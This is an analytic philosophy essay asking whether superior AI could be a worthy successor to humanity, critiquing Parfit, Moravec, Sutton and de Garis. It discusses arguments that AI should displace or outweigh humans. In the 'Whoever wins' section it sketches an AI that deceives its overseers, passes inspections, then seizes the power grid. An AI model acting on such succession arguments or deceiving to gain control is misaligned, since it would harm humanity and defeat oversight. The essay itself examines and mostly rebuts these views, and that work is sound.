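The total rule protects humans only while machines are rare. A population of 80,000 such machines would equal all of humanity, and software is easy to copy. One could object that 80,000 identical machines proving the same theorem produce only one achievement. That seems right, but the same reasoning would discount most of what humans know, since billions of us know the same things.

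We may not understand what level 1,000,000 would be, either. Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a being who gains more happiness from any resource than everyone else loses by giving it up. Derek Parfit, in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (2004, first published in 1986), replied that such a life would have to be millions of times as much worth living as ours. He thought we couldn't imagine this even dimly, and that we can't test a moral principle on a case we can't imagine. A high score for excellence is easier to imagine. On the scoring that gave Ana twelve points for her twelve phone numbers, a machine that had memorised a million of them would reach 1,000,000, but nobody would think that score justified replacing anyone.

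### Hurka's compromise

The total rule, which some humans may find reassuring, also has troubling consequences. Parfit showed that if we judge populations by their total happiness, ten billion people with wonderful lives would be worse than some much larger population whose lives were barely worth living. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion. He imagined the larger population living on muzak and potatoes, with no suffering and almost nothing good. Similarly, under a total rule for excellence, enough beings who could each do one simple sum would outrank all the mathematicians who have ever lived put together.

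In *Value and population size* (1983), Hurka proposed a compromise in which adding people matters more when there are few of them than when there are many. According to Sider's *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?* (1991), Hurka supported this by pointing out that we work hard to save the last members of an endangered species because so few are left.

Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021), in *Revisiting variable-value population principles*, express the idea as a formula. When everyone has the same level of wellbeing, the value of a world is that level multiplied by f(n), where n is the population size and f never falls as n grows. This is the total rule if f(n) is proportional to n, and the average rule if f(n) is constant. To avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, f has to level off, so that extra people eventually add almost nothing.

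Hurka was writing about how well people's lives go, but we can do the same arithmetic with excellence. If f(1) is 1, the machine's world is worth 1,000,000. The humans' world is worth 10 × f(8 billion), so it is worth more than the machine's only if f(8 billion) is more than 100,000. Suppose each extra individual counts for one part in 10,000 less than the one before. Then f levels off at 10,000, and the humans' world is worth 100,000, a tenth as much as the machine's. If each counts for only one part in a million less, f levels off at a million, and the humans' world is worth 10,000,000, ten times as much as the machine's.

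No intuition about the value of people is precise enough to choose between those two rates, but there is some indirect evidence. *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests* (2024) starts from plausible figures for how many people there have been and will be, and how well they live. It adds a very weak form of the claim that an extra good life doesn't make things worse. Two leading variable-value theories then become almost identical to the total rule. On that result, the humans would outweigh one machine but not a large enough number of machines.

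The compromise also shares a problem with the average rule. As Sider explains, it implies that adding someone with a good life can make the world worse if her life is below average. In *The diminishing marginal value of happy people*, James Hudson argued that this makes the theory no better than its rivals. Sider takes from Hudson the case of a happy hermit who never meets anyone. On the average rule, whether it is right to create him depends on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, which seems absurd. Similarly, if the machine and the humans existed together, the machine would raise the average slightly above 10, and every new child at level 10 would then make the world worse.

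Sider avoided this by ranking people from best off to worst off and counting each for slightly less than the person before, so that an extra good life always adds something. But this gives the most weight to the best off, and Sider didn't endorse the theory, partly because of what it implies about distributing benefits. Bossert and colleagues prove a more general result about theories like Hurka's. If such a theory avoids the Repugnant Conclusion and meets a mild condition on how it treats inequality in very large populations, it implies that adding people whose lives are worse than nothing can be better than adding people whose lives are good.

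The endangered-species analogy may be a better guide than the formula. We try to save the last rhinos because they are rhinos, however many beetles there are. If scarcity within a kind is what matters, then the last few thousand humans would be extremely valuable however many brilliant machines existed. The formula leaves this out because it counts humans and machines together.

### Parfit on losing the best things in life

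Parfit looked for another way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. He imagined a series of changes in which the best-off people lose a little and an equally large, worse-off group gains much more. Each change looks like an improvement, yet after enough of them everyone's life is barely worth living. He suggested that the series goes wrong because the best things in life disappear, meaning the best creative activity, aesthetic experience and relationships. In one change the world loses Mozart's music, in the next Haydn's, and later Venice and Verona. Parfit thought one could plausibly claim that a change is for the worse if it destroys one of these things, even if it brings a large net benefit to the people it affects.

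Parfit called this view perfectionism and distinguished it from elitism, the view that the condition of the best-off people matters most. Suppose people in a larger population were worse off only because they heard good music a few times in their lives rather than often, but the music was slightly better. Parfit would no longer have thought their world worse, but an elitist would, because its best-off people would be worse off.

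He defended the idea by imagining a choice between two lives for himself, a century of ecstasy or an eternity with nothing but muzak and potatoes. Every day of the eternal life would be worth living, but he thought the century would be better for him, because no amount of the lesser value could equal the value of the century. Someone who thinks every good lies on one scale has to disagree, since the same small amount of value added every day for ever eventually exceeds any finite sum.

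The things Parfit considered best are mostly things that people do and experience, so his view gives little support to a successor that experiences nothing. He was concerned partly about the value of each life for the person who lives it, and partly about "the disappearance from the world" of certain kinds of experience and activity. A machine that produced new symphonies that nobody heard would not preserve those experiences. Parfit also rejected what he called the Nietzschean view that preventing great suffering matters less than preserving the best things.

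In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2016), he returned to the idea with a more direct argument against it, which compares three imaginary worlds. In the first, everyone has a well-being level of 100. The second has the same number of people at level 200, plus a million times as many at level 1. The third has as many people as the second, all at level 2. The second world seems better than the first, because the same number of people live much better lives and everyone else's life is worth living. The third seems better than the second, because it has nearly twice as much well-being, shared equally. So the third should be better than the first.

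Parfit thought the third world was worse than the second, because at level 2 there would be no art, science, deep love or friendship. But he thought that if we had to choose between them, we might still be obliged to choose the third for the sake of the people who would gain.

### A chain of small steps

The main objection to giving the best things this kind of priority is that no sharp line separates them from the rest. Haydn is nearly as good as Mozart, someone else is nearly as good as Haydn, and so on down to muzak. If ten billion people live at level 100, we could lower everyone by one per cent and double the population. Most people would think some increase in numbers could make up for such a small loss, and if doubling isn't enough we can multiply by a thousand. After 459 such steps everyone is below level 1, but if each world is better than the one before, the last is better than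 the first.

To stop this, a perfectionist seems to need a step at which a one per cent loss outweighs any gain in numbers, however large. It's hard to believe that there is one. In 1986 Parfit admitted that his perfectionism sometimes seemed "crazy" to him.

In 2016 Parfit replied that the argument assumes that comparisons of value are precise. Your life as a doctor might be neither better nor worse than your life as a fairly successful writer, and also neither better nor worse than your life as a slightly more successful writer, because the two careers are too different for a slight improvement to matter. But the slightly more successful writer's life is plainly better than the other writer's. So two lives can each be neither better nor worse than a third, yet one can be better than the other. Similarly, each of the 459 worlds could be neither better nor worse than its neighbour, even if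 the last was much worse than the first.

This removes the need for a sharp line, but Parfit still has to say that some slight loss of quality can't be made up by any number of extra people. The claim looks worse when we split a step into two changes. Starting again at level 100, the first change raises everyone to 101 and adds a million times as many people at 95. The second puts everyone at 99, which takes two points from the original people and gives four points to a million times as many. Parfit conceded that it wasn't plausible in itself to deny that the second change is an improvement, but he denied it anyway because he found the Repugnant Conclusion even harder to believe.

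Whether this is a good trade depends on how bad the conclusion is. *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the repugnant conclusion* argues that some versions of it aren't repugnant, which would mean Parfit gives up too much to avoid it. Others question the chain of steps that leads to it. Thomas (2016), in *Topics in population ethics*, argues that some of the impossibility proofs in this field have little more force than the old puzzle about the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap. Parfit considered that comparison in 1986 and thought it failed against his own argument, because the puzzle relies on steps that seem to make no difference, whereas each of his steps seems to make things better.

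Parfit followed the chain down through our evolutionary ancestors to the earliest animals that could feel, and he denied that any number of lizards basking in the sun could be better than many excellent human lives. The chain can also run upwards. If he was right, there might be beings whose lives are better than ours in the way that ours are better than lizards'. The best human music might be muzak to them. Any number of human lives would then count for less than a few of theirs.

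It is therefore hard to resist both kinds of replacement. If numbers can make up for quality, humanity could have to give way to a vast population of simple, contented minds. If they can't, it could have to give way to a few far superior ones. Someone who rejects both conclusions would have to say that numbers can't make up for the difference in quality between simple minds and us, but can make up for any difference between us and superior minds. This view isn't absurd, though we have an obvious interest in believing it. Human lives already include art, science and love, and a being with more of these might not have anything of a different kind.

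### Does greater ability give a being greater moral status?

So far the machine's excellence has counted only as something that makes the world better. A stronger claim is that the machine itself matters more than we do. If a lifeboat has room for either a child or a dog, most people think the child should get the place, and many explain this by the child's greater mental capacities, actual or potential. If they are right, a machine whose capacities exceeded ours by as much as ours exceed a dog's might have a better claim to the place than any of us.

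In *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (2009), the philosopher Jeff McMahan challenges those who rank humans above animals because of their psychological capacities. They have to explain why capacities beyond the human level wouldn't confer a still higher status, and why differences in capacity among humans don't already give some humans a higher status than others.

Allen Buchanan, in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), answered that someone has the status of a person by meeting a threshold. Roughly, anyone who can understand moral reasons and act on them is a person, and doing this brilliantly rather than adequately doesn't make someone more of a person. Buchanan allowed that a society built around highly enhanced people might exclude others from some activities, as we stop children from driving. This would be a serious loss, but it wouldn't show that the excluded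 people mattered less.

Nicholas Agar argued in 2013 that a moral status higher than that of persons is possible. Stones have no moral status, creatures that can feel have some, and persons have more. He saw no good reason to assume that the series ends with us. We may be unable to say what a higher status would depend on because we lack the capacities to understand it, just as a dog can't understand what makes someone a person. But he concluded that it would be wrong to create such beings, because they might be entitled to sacrifice ordinary people for their own benefit, and if we never create them, they won't exist to complain.

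*Superhuman Moral Standing* (2026), an essay by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, describes three ways a being might come to matter more than a human. One is to have much more of something that already counts, such as the capacity for pleasure, reasoning or creative play. Schwitzgebel sees the same difficulty that Buchanan's threshold is meant to solve, which is that we don't think people with stronger joys and sorrows deserve more consideration than placid people, or that more rational or creative people deserve more than others. A superhuman might then be far above the threshold and still be only our equal. To matter more, it would need either so much more of the capacity that the difference became one of kind, or interests so rich that they carried more weight in practice even though its formal status was the same as ours.

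The second possibility is close to Agar's. A being might have some capacity that we can't conceive of, as a sea turtle can't conceive of cryptocurrency. Schwitzgebel thinks this is hard to rule out for anyone who believes that moral status rests on several capacities, because there's no clear reason to think humans have them all. Even if he's right, this can't help us choose a successor, because we couldn't tell a machine that had the unknown capacity from one that only claimed to have it. A sufficiently clever machine could make the claim convincingly.

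Finally, we may be unable to count the individuals. Schwitzgebel imagines a "fission-fusion monster" that can split into a hundred copies and later merge again, and he doubts there is a definite answer to whether it deserves the consideration due to one person or a hundred. This matters for the total rule, under which the humans beat one machine but only tie with 80,000. If the machine could divide itself whenever someone counted, how it chose to organise itself would decide whether it outweighed humanity.

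Even if a machine had a higher status than ours, it wouldn't have a right to our place. Most people rank humans above frogs, and they may be right to save a drowning woman before a frog, but it doesn't follow that humans may drain every pond where frogs live. A machine that nobody has built yet has an even weaker claim, because it has no interests for us to neglect.

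## Moravec and Sutton on AI as the next stage of evolution

A stranger has no right to take our place, even if superior to us, but we expect our children to take it eventually. The roboticist Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University based his case for machine successors on that expectation, first in *Mind Children* (1988) and then in *Robot* (1998). According to Truthdig, he described himself in a 1989 article as "an author who cheerfully concludes that the human race is in its last century".

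### Machines as heirs

Moravec started from the fact that humans inherit in two ways. Genes pass from parent to child and change slowly, while language, tools, laws and science pass from mind to mind and can change greatly within a single generation. A modern office worker has almost the same genes as a cave painter but lives a very different life because of what other people have taught her.

Until now culture has needed human brains. A book can store a proof but can't check or improve it. Moravec expected robots to become able to do everything people do, including building better robots, and culture could then continue without us. He compared this to the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's theory that the first things to reproduce on Earth were clay crystals. In this theory, some crystals used carbon molecules to help them reproduce, and eventually the carbon molecules could reproduce without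 the clay. In the same way, genes built brains that could hold culture, and culture would eventually continue without genes. The comparison helps show how one kind of inheritance could replace another, but people, unlike clay, could be harmed by being replaced.

Moravec thought that very little need be lost if biological humans disappeared. The machines could remember almost everything about us, perhaps even how individual minds worked, and he thought they would benefit from doing so. People could also join them. He imagined a robot surgeon that scans a conscious patient's brain layer by layer and replaces each layer with a simulation, while the patient presses a button to compare the simulation with the original. At the end, the mind runs on a computer and the body dies. Moravec held that the patient survives, because he saw a person as a pattern that can move from one material to another.

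Even if Moravec is right that a person is a pattern that could continue in a machine, people whom the machines merely remember don't survive. A daughter may remember her mother's jokes, opinions and recipes perfectly, but her mother is still dead. If the machines used their records to run the mother's mind again, she might be back. But then humanity would have survived in a new form. The machines would deserve our thanks for keeping us alive, but that wouldn't make them a worthy replacement.

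In *Robot*, Moravec called the machines "ourselves in more potent form" and wrote that we should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". He thought we could probably arrange a comfortable retirement first, with tame superintelligences to look after us for a while. Few families live by this rule, and grandparents who no longer contribute keep their homes and their doctors. Humanity doesn't grow old as a parent does, because people keep having babies, who inherit our culture too. Machines that took over the Earth would displace those children, whose claim to it is at least as good.

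Machines that inherit our culture also might not feel anything, even if they go on performing our symphonies and correcting our textbooks. This didn't much trouble Moravec, because he argued in *Robot* that whether something is conscious is a matter of interpretation. If he is right, there may be no definite answer to whether a succession would benefit the machines. But his view is hard to believe about pain, because a toothache hurts however anyone interprets it.

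### Inheritance or ability?

The words "more potent" refer to ability rather than inheritance. Aliens who were far cleverer than humans and had never heard of us would have a strong claim to our place if ability is what counts, but none if inheritance is. A machine exactly as clever as the average person and brought up on human books, music and jokes would be our heir in Moravec's sense, but it would have no advantage in ability. Moravec's robots are both our heirs and more able than us, so readers who approve of them may not know whether they do so because of the robots' inheritance or their ability.

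A successor's intelligence and its inheritance from us are likely to conflict over time. A machine that redesigns itself quickly is more likely to become brilliant, but also more likely to discard what it got from us. Someone who cares mainly about inheritance should want the machines to change slowly, or to keep parts of our culture that make them less capable. Moravec accepted losing some of that inheritance, because he thought that surviving in the long run would mean giving up parts of ourselves to keep pace with evolving competitors.

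The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who has taken up Moravec's argument, relies even less on inheritance. In his February talk *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) contrasted today's AI, which learns from human data, with a future AI that will learn from its own experience and be much more powerful. A system that has learned from most of what people have written can fairly be called our cultural heir, but the description would fit the kind Sutton prefers less well.

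### Sutton's age of design

Sutton, of the University of Alberta, shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in 2025 for his work on reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. He is also trying to build the kind of mind he describes. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, reports that Sutton wants an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses.

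In his 2023 talk *AI Succession*, Sutton quoted Moravec's advice about bowing out. Moravec wrote in *Robot* that machines may "displace us from existence", a phrase Truthdig misattributes to Sutton. Sutton himself added the idea that succession is part of the history of the universe. In the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he described four stages to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in which dust collected into stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and living things are now giving rise to designed things.

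Sutton calls animals and plants replicators because they make copies of themselves without understanding how the copies work. Parents can make an intelligent child without knowing what intelligence is. Once engineers understand intelligence, they can change it deliberately, and the AIs they design can design other AIs. He thinks we should be proud of bringing this about.

The line between replicating and designing is less clear than this suggests. The most capable AI systems of 2026 are trained on huge quantities of data, and their makers understand the training much better than the result, which is roughly the position of a parent. The AI that Sutton wants would learn from its own experience, so people would design the learner but not most of what it comes to know. Software is also very easy to copy, so an age of design could contain more replication than any age before it.

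The order of the stages also doesn't tell us which is best. Astronomers expect the last stars to burn out and leave a dark universe that will last far longer than the bright one. If later stages were always better, the dark one would be the best. Sutton therefore needs some other measure of progress. Truthdig quotes another AI researcher, Jürgen Schmidhuber, who takes comfort in the universe moving towards higher complexity, and effective accelerationists look for a direction in thermodynamics. Sutton speaks of the most *interesting* things in the universe, but calling something interesting is a judgment of value that needs its own defence. He has also described the succession as "beyond humanity, beyond life, beyond good and bad", but if so, it's unclear why anyone should be proud of it.

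According to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*, Sutton said in 2025 that humans have a role in the universe, and that building machines able to design things for themselves is part of it. A role can be a part that something happens to play, or a job that someone ought to do. The Moon has a role in the tides but no duty to keep it up, whereas a night nurse has a duty to her patients because she agreed to look after them. Humans may well turn out to play a part like the Moon's in the arrival of AI. We would have a duty like the nurse's only if we had taken it on, and the universe isn't something we can agree to work for. Even if we had such a duty, fulfilling it wouldn't oblige us to disappear.

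### Is succession inevitable?

Sutton gave Patel four reasons for thinking succession is inevitable. No government or organisation represents a unified human view of how the world should run. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works. They won't stop at the human level. And over time, the most intelligent things will gain resources and power. He called all four clear and sure to happen, and Patel agreed with them.

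The first reason is true, but governments can restrict a technology without a unified view of how to run the world. Countries that agreed about little else signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and then phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. AI is worth far more money than aerosol propellant, so an agreement to control it would be harder to reach and enforce, but that is a weaker claim than Sutton's.

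The second and third reasons are plausible over a long enough period. Brains are physical objects, and it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had already reached the limit of what such objects can do. But "eventually" could mean a long time. BetaKit reports that Sutton put the chance of something like artificial general intelligence at one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040, leaving an even chance that it takes longer.

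The weakest of the four claims is that the most intelligent things gain power. Sutton himself told Patel that most people have no influence over who controls the atom bombs, and the people who do aren't usually the most intelligent. The claim seems more plausible when the gap in intelligence is as wide as the one between humans and chimpanzees. But humans displaced chimpanzees partly because they wanted land and food, and a highly intelligent machine that didn't want those things might not try to displace humans.

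Small doubts about each of the four add up. If each were 90 per cent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold would be 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent.

Sutton's conclusion is also milder than the word "succession" suggests. He says that power will pass to AIs or to humans enhanced by AI, and ordinary humans might live on under either. He allows that this transition could go well or badly. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes a 2023 conference in Toronto where Sutton suggested treating some AIs more like citizens than tools, and hoped that they would cooperate with humans despite having different goals. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google said that there were virtually no historical cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. The moa, which people hunted to extinction within a few centuries of reaching New Zealand, seems to be one such case. Sutton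 agreed that his goal was to avoid dominance.

### Spencer, Huxley and Moore on evolution and goodness

All four of Sutton's reasons describe how things are or will be. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume remarked that writers on morality tend to move from claims about what *is* to claims about what *ought* to be without explaining the step. Sutton does this when he concludes that we should not resist succession. He could fill the gap with a premise about value, such as that whatever evolves later is better or that the most intelligent beings ought to have power, but he would then have to defend it.

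The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer tried to defend something like the first. In *The Data of Ethics* (1879), he traced conduct from microscopic creatures that swim at random up to people who plan for their children and cooperate with strangers. He thought conduct was more evolved when it did more to lengthen and enrich the lives of the agent, its offspring and its fellows, and he concluded that the conduct we call good is the relatively more evolved kind.

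Spencer also held that life is worth having only if it brings more pleasure than pain, and he was confident that it does. So he ultimately valued evolved conduct for the happiness it produces. If evolution led to machines that felt nothing, his reason for approving of it would no longer apply.

T. H. Huxley, the biologist famous for publicly defending Darwin, rejected the link between evolution and goodness in *Evolution and Ethics*, a lecture he gave at Oxford in 1893. He complained that "fittest" sounds like "best", though which organisms are fittest depends on the conditions. If the northern hemisphere cooled again, he said, the fittest plants might be lichens and the tiny organisms that turn snow red. He also said that the thief and the murderer follow nature as much as the philanthropist does. Evolution may explain how we came to be both kind and cruel, but it doesn't show which we should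 be. Huxley thought ethical progress depended on fighting the process that produced us rather than imitating it.

Huxley overstated the conflict, since evolution also gave us parental love and sympathy, as he knew. But to rebut Spencer, he only needed to show that the wrong side sometimes wins the struggle for existence.

In Chapter II of *Principia Ethica*, Moore argued against Spencer that "survival of the fittest" means only the survival of the fittest to survive, not of what is fittest for some good purpose. He suspected Spencer of the naturalistic fallacy, his term for defining goodness as some natural property, such as being more evolved. We can know that something is more evolved and still sensibly ask whether it is good, so "more evolved" and "good" can't mean the same thing.

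Later philosophers found a flaw in this argument. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, yet it turned out to be. Goodness might likewise turn out to be a natural property, even if "good" and the term for that property differ in meaning. But chemists had to discover that water is H₂O, and nobody has made a comparable discovery that being good is the same as being more evolved.

Moore allowed that more evolved things might also happen to be better. But to find out, we would have to judge whether they were good. If we can do that, we can judge a successor without asking what stage of evolution it belongs to.

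### "Whoever wins"

In May 2026 Sutton seemed not to judge worth separately from winning. He told the journalist Sigal Samuel, in an exchange published by Vox, that the winner should be "whoever wins".

This criterion for a successor is self-validating because every possible winner would pass it, so passing shows nothing about a winner's worth. The criterion is also useless for choosing between futures, since whichever future we got would count as the right one.

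A virus that killed every human being would be a worthy winner by this criterion, even though it couldn't think or feel and would probably die out soon after its last host.

Sutton would presumably reply that he meant a contest between intelligent beings. But a warning he gave Patel suggests that winning isn't his real standard even there. He imagined an AI that sends out copies of itself to learn things and then absorbs what they bring back. The new material might contain viruses or hidden goals that take over the mind that reads it, he said, and this could be "your destruction rather than your increment in knowledge". He described this as destruction even though the hidden goals would have won the contest.

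A conquering army is intelligent, so limiting the contest to intelligent beings doesn't exclude it. In 1258 the Mongols sacked Baghdad, one of the great centres of learning in the medieval world. This showed that they were better at siege warfare, but hardly anyone concludes that they were better at everything that made Baghdad worth living in. Patel made a similar point when Sutton suggested that we could regard AIs as our offspring. Patel said that Nazis were humans, and that we would worry about handing power to the next generation if we expected them to be Nazis. Sutton answered that most people have little influence over the future anyway, and that he thinks the present state of the world is pretty bad. Both may be true, but neither is a reason to prefer one successor to another.

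An AI that wins by deceit is a harder case, because it does have great ability. If a company's system convinces its overseers that it shares their aims, passes every inspection and stops pretending once it controls the power grid, it has out-thought everyone involved. It therefore passes a test of intelligence as well as the test of winning. Our complaint is that people gave it control because it deceived them, so to reject this successor we need a criterion that covers how it got its position.

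Sutton may have had a fair procedure in mind. An election official who is asked who should win on Sunday can rightly answer "whoever wins". She means that nobody may fix the result in advance, provided the rules are fair, not that the winner is always the best candidate. This reading would fit Sutton's politics. In his February 2026 talk he argued for decentralised cooperation, among AIs as among people, and against centralised control motivated by fear. He had also told Patel in 2025 that change should be voluntary rather than imposed on people, and called this a very important point.

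If the rules are fair and the change is voluntary, the criterion is no longer self-validating, and the virus, the army and the deceiver would all fail it. But these conditions are hard to reconcile with Sutton's claim that succession is inevitable, because a change that nobody can refuse isn't voluntary. His first reason for thinking it inevitable was that humans don't agree about how the world should run, so some of them will surely refuse. Either their refusal counts, and succession may never happen, or somebody imposes it on them. Extinction would also deny humans the chance to compete again, which the losers of an election have.

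### Winning as evidence of ability

The best defence of judging successors by results is that winning is fallible evidence of ability, and ability is what makes a successor worthy. We may have no direct way to measure minds far beyond our own, so we look at how they do in open competition. In 1980 Rosie Ruiz was the first woman to cross the finish line in the Boston Marathon, but officials took away her title after concluding that she had joined the race near the end. They could do so because finishing first is not the same as being the fastest runner. Similarly, someone who treats winning as evidence can deny that a virus that outcompeted humanity would be a worthy successor.

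This fits some of what Sutton has said better than "whoever wins" does. According to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he had asked why an AI that became smarter than people, and could therefore become more powerful, shouldn't do so. When an interviewer asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". He added that it would be all right for us to go if we were really holding the universe back from being the best it could be. A winner could fail that condition, though Sutton would have to say what the best universe is like.

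How much we can infer about a winner from its victory depends on the contest. Smallpox greatly helped the Spanish conquer Mexico, and immunity to smallpox isn't a form of intelligence. An AI might win because it had more computer chips than its rivals, or because its makers had removed safeguards that other makers kept.

Victory can also be evidence against other qualities we might want in a successor. Imagine a hundred possible histories, each with one AI, all equally able. In fifty of them the AI would never take power by force or fraud, and people put it in charge in five. In the other fifty the AI has no such scruples, and it ends up in charge in twenty-five. Only five of the thirty winners are scrupulous, so the chance that an AI has scruples falls from one in two to one in six once we learn that it won. These numbers are invented, but an unscrupulous AI can try everything a scrupulous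 one can, and more. It would do worse only if people could recognise scruples and reward them, and a good deceiver makes that difficult.

Suppose we solve all this, so that the contest is fair and the most able candidate always wins. We would then know who is most able, but we could still ask Moore's question about whether it is good for the most able to take over, and the result of the contest can't settle that. Similarly, a man who doubts that the strongest person in his village is entitled to take his house won't change his mind because the village has found a fairer way to test strength.

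## De Garis, Goertzel and two kinds of cosmism

Hugo de Garis thinks it would be good for the most capable beings to take over, and that one advanced machine could be worth a trillion trillion human beings. He spent much of his career trying to build artificial brains, in Japan, Belgium, the United States and China. He calls the machine an artilect, short for "artificial intellect", and imagines it as something close to a god. He also expects the quarrel over whether to build it to end in a war that kills billions of people.

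De Garis raised the problem with philosophers in an essay written in 1989. In *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), he compared AI researchers with the nuclear physicists of the 1930s, few of whom thought hard about where splitting the atom would lead. He observed that people control an atomic bomb because it has no intelligence, whereas an artilect would redesign itself by trial and error until no human could follow what it was doing. He asked whether mankind might still have a moral duty to start this next phase of evolution, so that refusing would be a "crime" on a cosmic scale.

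### Cosmists, Terrans and Cyborgs

De Garis expects the question of whether to build artilects (artificial intellects) to divide people as bitterly as the ownership of capital once did. Cosmists want to build them, and Terrans want to stop the Cosmists. Cyborgs want to become artilects by adding machinery to their brains.

The Terrans' best argument is that nobody could predict how an artilect would behave. A brain has about a quadrillion connections, which is too many for anyone to design. So de Garis (2001), in *The Artilect War*, a draft of the book he published in 2005, argues that engineers will have to evolve artificial brains by making random changes, testing the results and keeping whatever works. This can produce a machine that works very well without anyone knowing why. Nobody could then estimate the chance that it will turn on us, and even a factory test would be risky, because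 the machine might surpass its testers partway through. The Terrans conclude that building even one artilect is unsafe. The argument still holds up, because the makers of today's AI systems also understand their products poorly. But it leads the Terrans to an ugly position, since they would kill a few million Cosmists to protect billions of other people.

The Cyborgs want to know what being an artilect is like, and some of them hope that if everyone joined them, there would be nobody left to fight. De Garis replies that people would never all change at the same rate. He also calculates that a few cubic centimetres of circuitry built at the scale of atoms could process about 10³⁹ bits a second, against 10¹⁶ for a human brain, so the human part of a Cyborg would do about one part in 10²³ of the thinking. He imagines a mother who has a grain of this material put into her baby's brain, and says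 she has in effect killed the baby. If he himself grew into an artilect the size of an asteroid, he says, his old self would be lost in it, so he might as well build one from scratch and think of it as his child. Many people hope to avoid being replaced by machines by merging with them, but if de Garis is right, a merger on this scale would still replace them.

In a 2008 conference paper also called *The Artilect War*, de Garis gives six arguments for the Cosmists. Three of them say that human curiosity, commercial demand and military rivalry will make artilects almost impossible to stop. All three could be true even if artilects were worthless. Two more concern how it feels to build a god. Cosmism would be a "scientist's religion", full of awe and compatible with physics. In the 2001 draft, de Garis also admits to wanting to leave a mark after his death, and calls an artilect "a magnificent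 pyramid". These are benefits to the builders, who may not live to enjoy them. The last argument, which he considers the strongest, is the "big picture". People live for about eighty years on one planet in a universe billions of years old with a trillion trillion stars, and he thinks our concerns are trivial beside it.

De Garis expects the war to begin with accidents. A household robot might poison its owners, or soldier robots might run out of control, and frightened governments would ban further progress. The most determined Cosmists would then go underground. He imagines a few hundred of them on an asteroid, posing as a mining company and armed with weapons that could devastate the Earth. The Cosmists know that the Terrans have to strike before the artilects become too clever to beat.

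De Garis estimates the deaths by extending a graph. In the 2008 paper, the graph rises from one million dead in the Napoleonic wars to between 50 and 100 million in the Second World War, and then to billions by the late twenty-first century. At best, it shows how many people a great war would kill. It gives no reason to expect one, and no war since 1945 has come close to the Second World War's total, although weapons have become far deadlier.

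De Garis also asks his audiences to vote on whether to build artilects despite the risk. He expected about one in ten to say yes, but usually about half do. A show of hands at the end of an exciting lecture doesn't commit anyone to anything, though, and he wondered whether people were voting at random because the ideas were new to them.

### Bacteria and Beethoven's Ninth

De Garis explains his own choice with a story. Visitors with godlike technology reach the Earth three billion years ago, when it holds only single-celled life, and alter the bacteria so that they can never evolve into anything larger. Plants, animals, Einstein and the Ninth Symphony never exist. He suggests that if this would have been a tragedy, stopping at human beings would be one too, and that the rise of larger creatures was "no picnic for the bacteria" either.

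Most people will agree that the visitors did something terrible, but they may have different reasons. A welfarist can say that the visitors prevented any creature from ever enjoying anything. That reason doesn't depend on the value of higher ability, and it doesn't apply to a world that already has eight billion people in it. The bacteria lost nothing that mattered to them, since a bacterium can't mind being eaten. They also didn't disappear, and a human body contains roughly as many bacterial cells as human ones. So if the story supports anything about artilects, it supports a future with both humans and artilects.

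In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (2001), de Garis called the extinction of humanity "less significant" than the artilects never being born. He admitted that this sounds monstrous.

De Garis is uneasy about his Cosmism. The Nazis murdered his second wife's mother at Auschwitz, and he has a recurring nightmare in which artilects kill his descendants. In the 2001 draft he calls himself publicly Terran and privately Cosmist. Asked why he didn't stop his research, he answered that useful machines would come decades before dangerous ones, that other people would carry on without him, and that warning the public gave it time to ban artilects if it wished. He also thought humanity had a better chance of surviving a war among humans than an attack by artilects. He then asked himself whether he would continue if he knew for certain that his work would lead to billions of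 deaths. He wrote that his "cold Cosmist side" would, but he also found the idea "totally repulsive", and he didn't resolve the conflict.

### What is one artilect worth?

De Garis never sets out his reasoning step by step, but it seems to need these premises.

1. An artilect would have about 10²⁴ times the ability of a human being.
2. A being's value rises in proportion to its ability.
3. The value of an outcome is the total value of the beings in it.
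4. We ought to bring about the more valuable outcome, even if people who never agreed to it die as a result.

It follows that we ought to build an artilect even if everyone dies. Someone could accept the first three premises and still reject the fourth because they think people have rights that no total can override. De Garis's disgust at his own conclusion suggests that part of him rejects the fourth premise too. The third premise is only one of several ways to combine excellence across individuals, but the argument depends mostly on the first two.

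The figure of 10²⁴ comes from a hardware calculation. In the 2008 paper, de Garis takes a human brain to have 10¹¹ neurons, each connected to about 10⁴ others, with each connection carrying at most about ten bits a second, for a total of 10¹⁶ bits a second. An object small enough to hold contains about 10²⁴ atoms. If each atom stored one bit and could switch in a quadrillionth of a second, the object would process 10³⁹ bits a second, which de Garis rounds up to 10⁴⁰. Dividing by the brain's rate gives a ratio of 10²⁴. For an artilect the size of an asteroid, the ratio is 10³⁶.

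De Garis expected memory chips to reach one bit per atom by 2020. IBM researchers stored a bit on a single atom in 2017, but commercial chips remain very far from that density. Even if such hardware is built, switching rates don't measure intelligence. The molecules in a cup of tea collide about 10³⁷ times a second, which is within a factor of a thousand of the hand-held artilect's switching rate, but the tea isn't intelligent. De Garis concedes that speed and size don't automatically produce intelligence, though he considers them prerequisites. He also noted in 2008 that the best supercomputers had nearly matched the brain's processing rate but were still far from intelligent. The fastest supercomputers now perform more than 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations a second. If value followed processing rate, each of these machines would already be worth at least a hundred people, yet nobody would save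 one from a fire instead of a hundred people.

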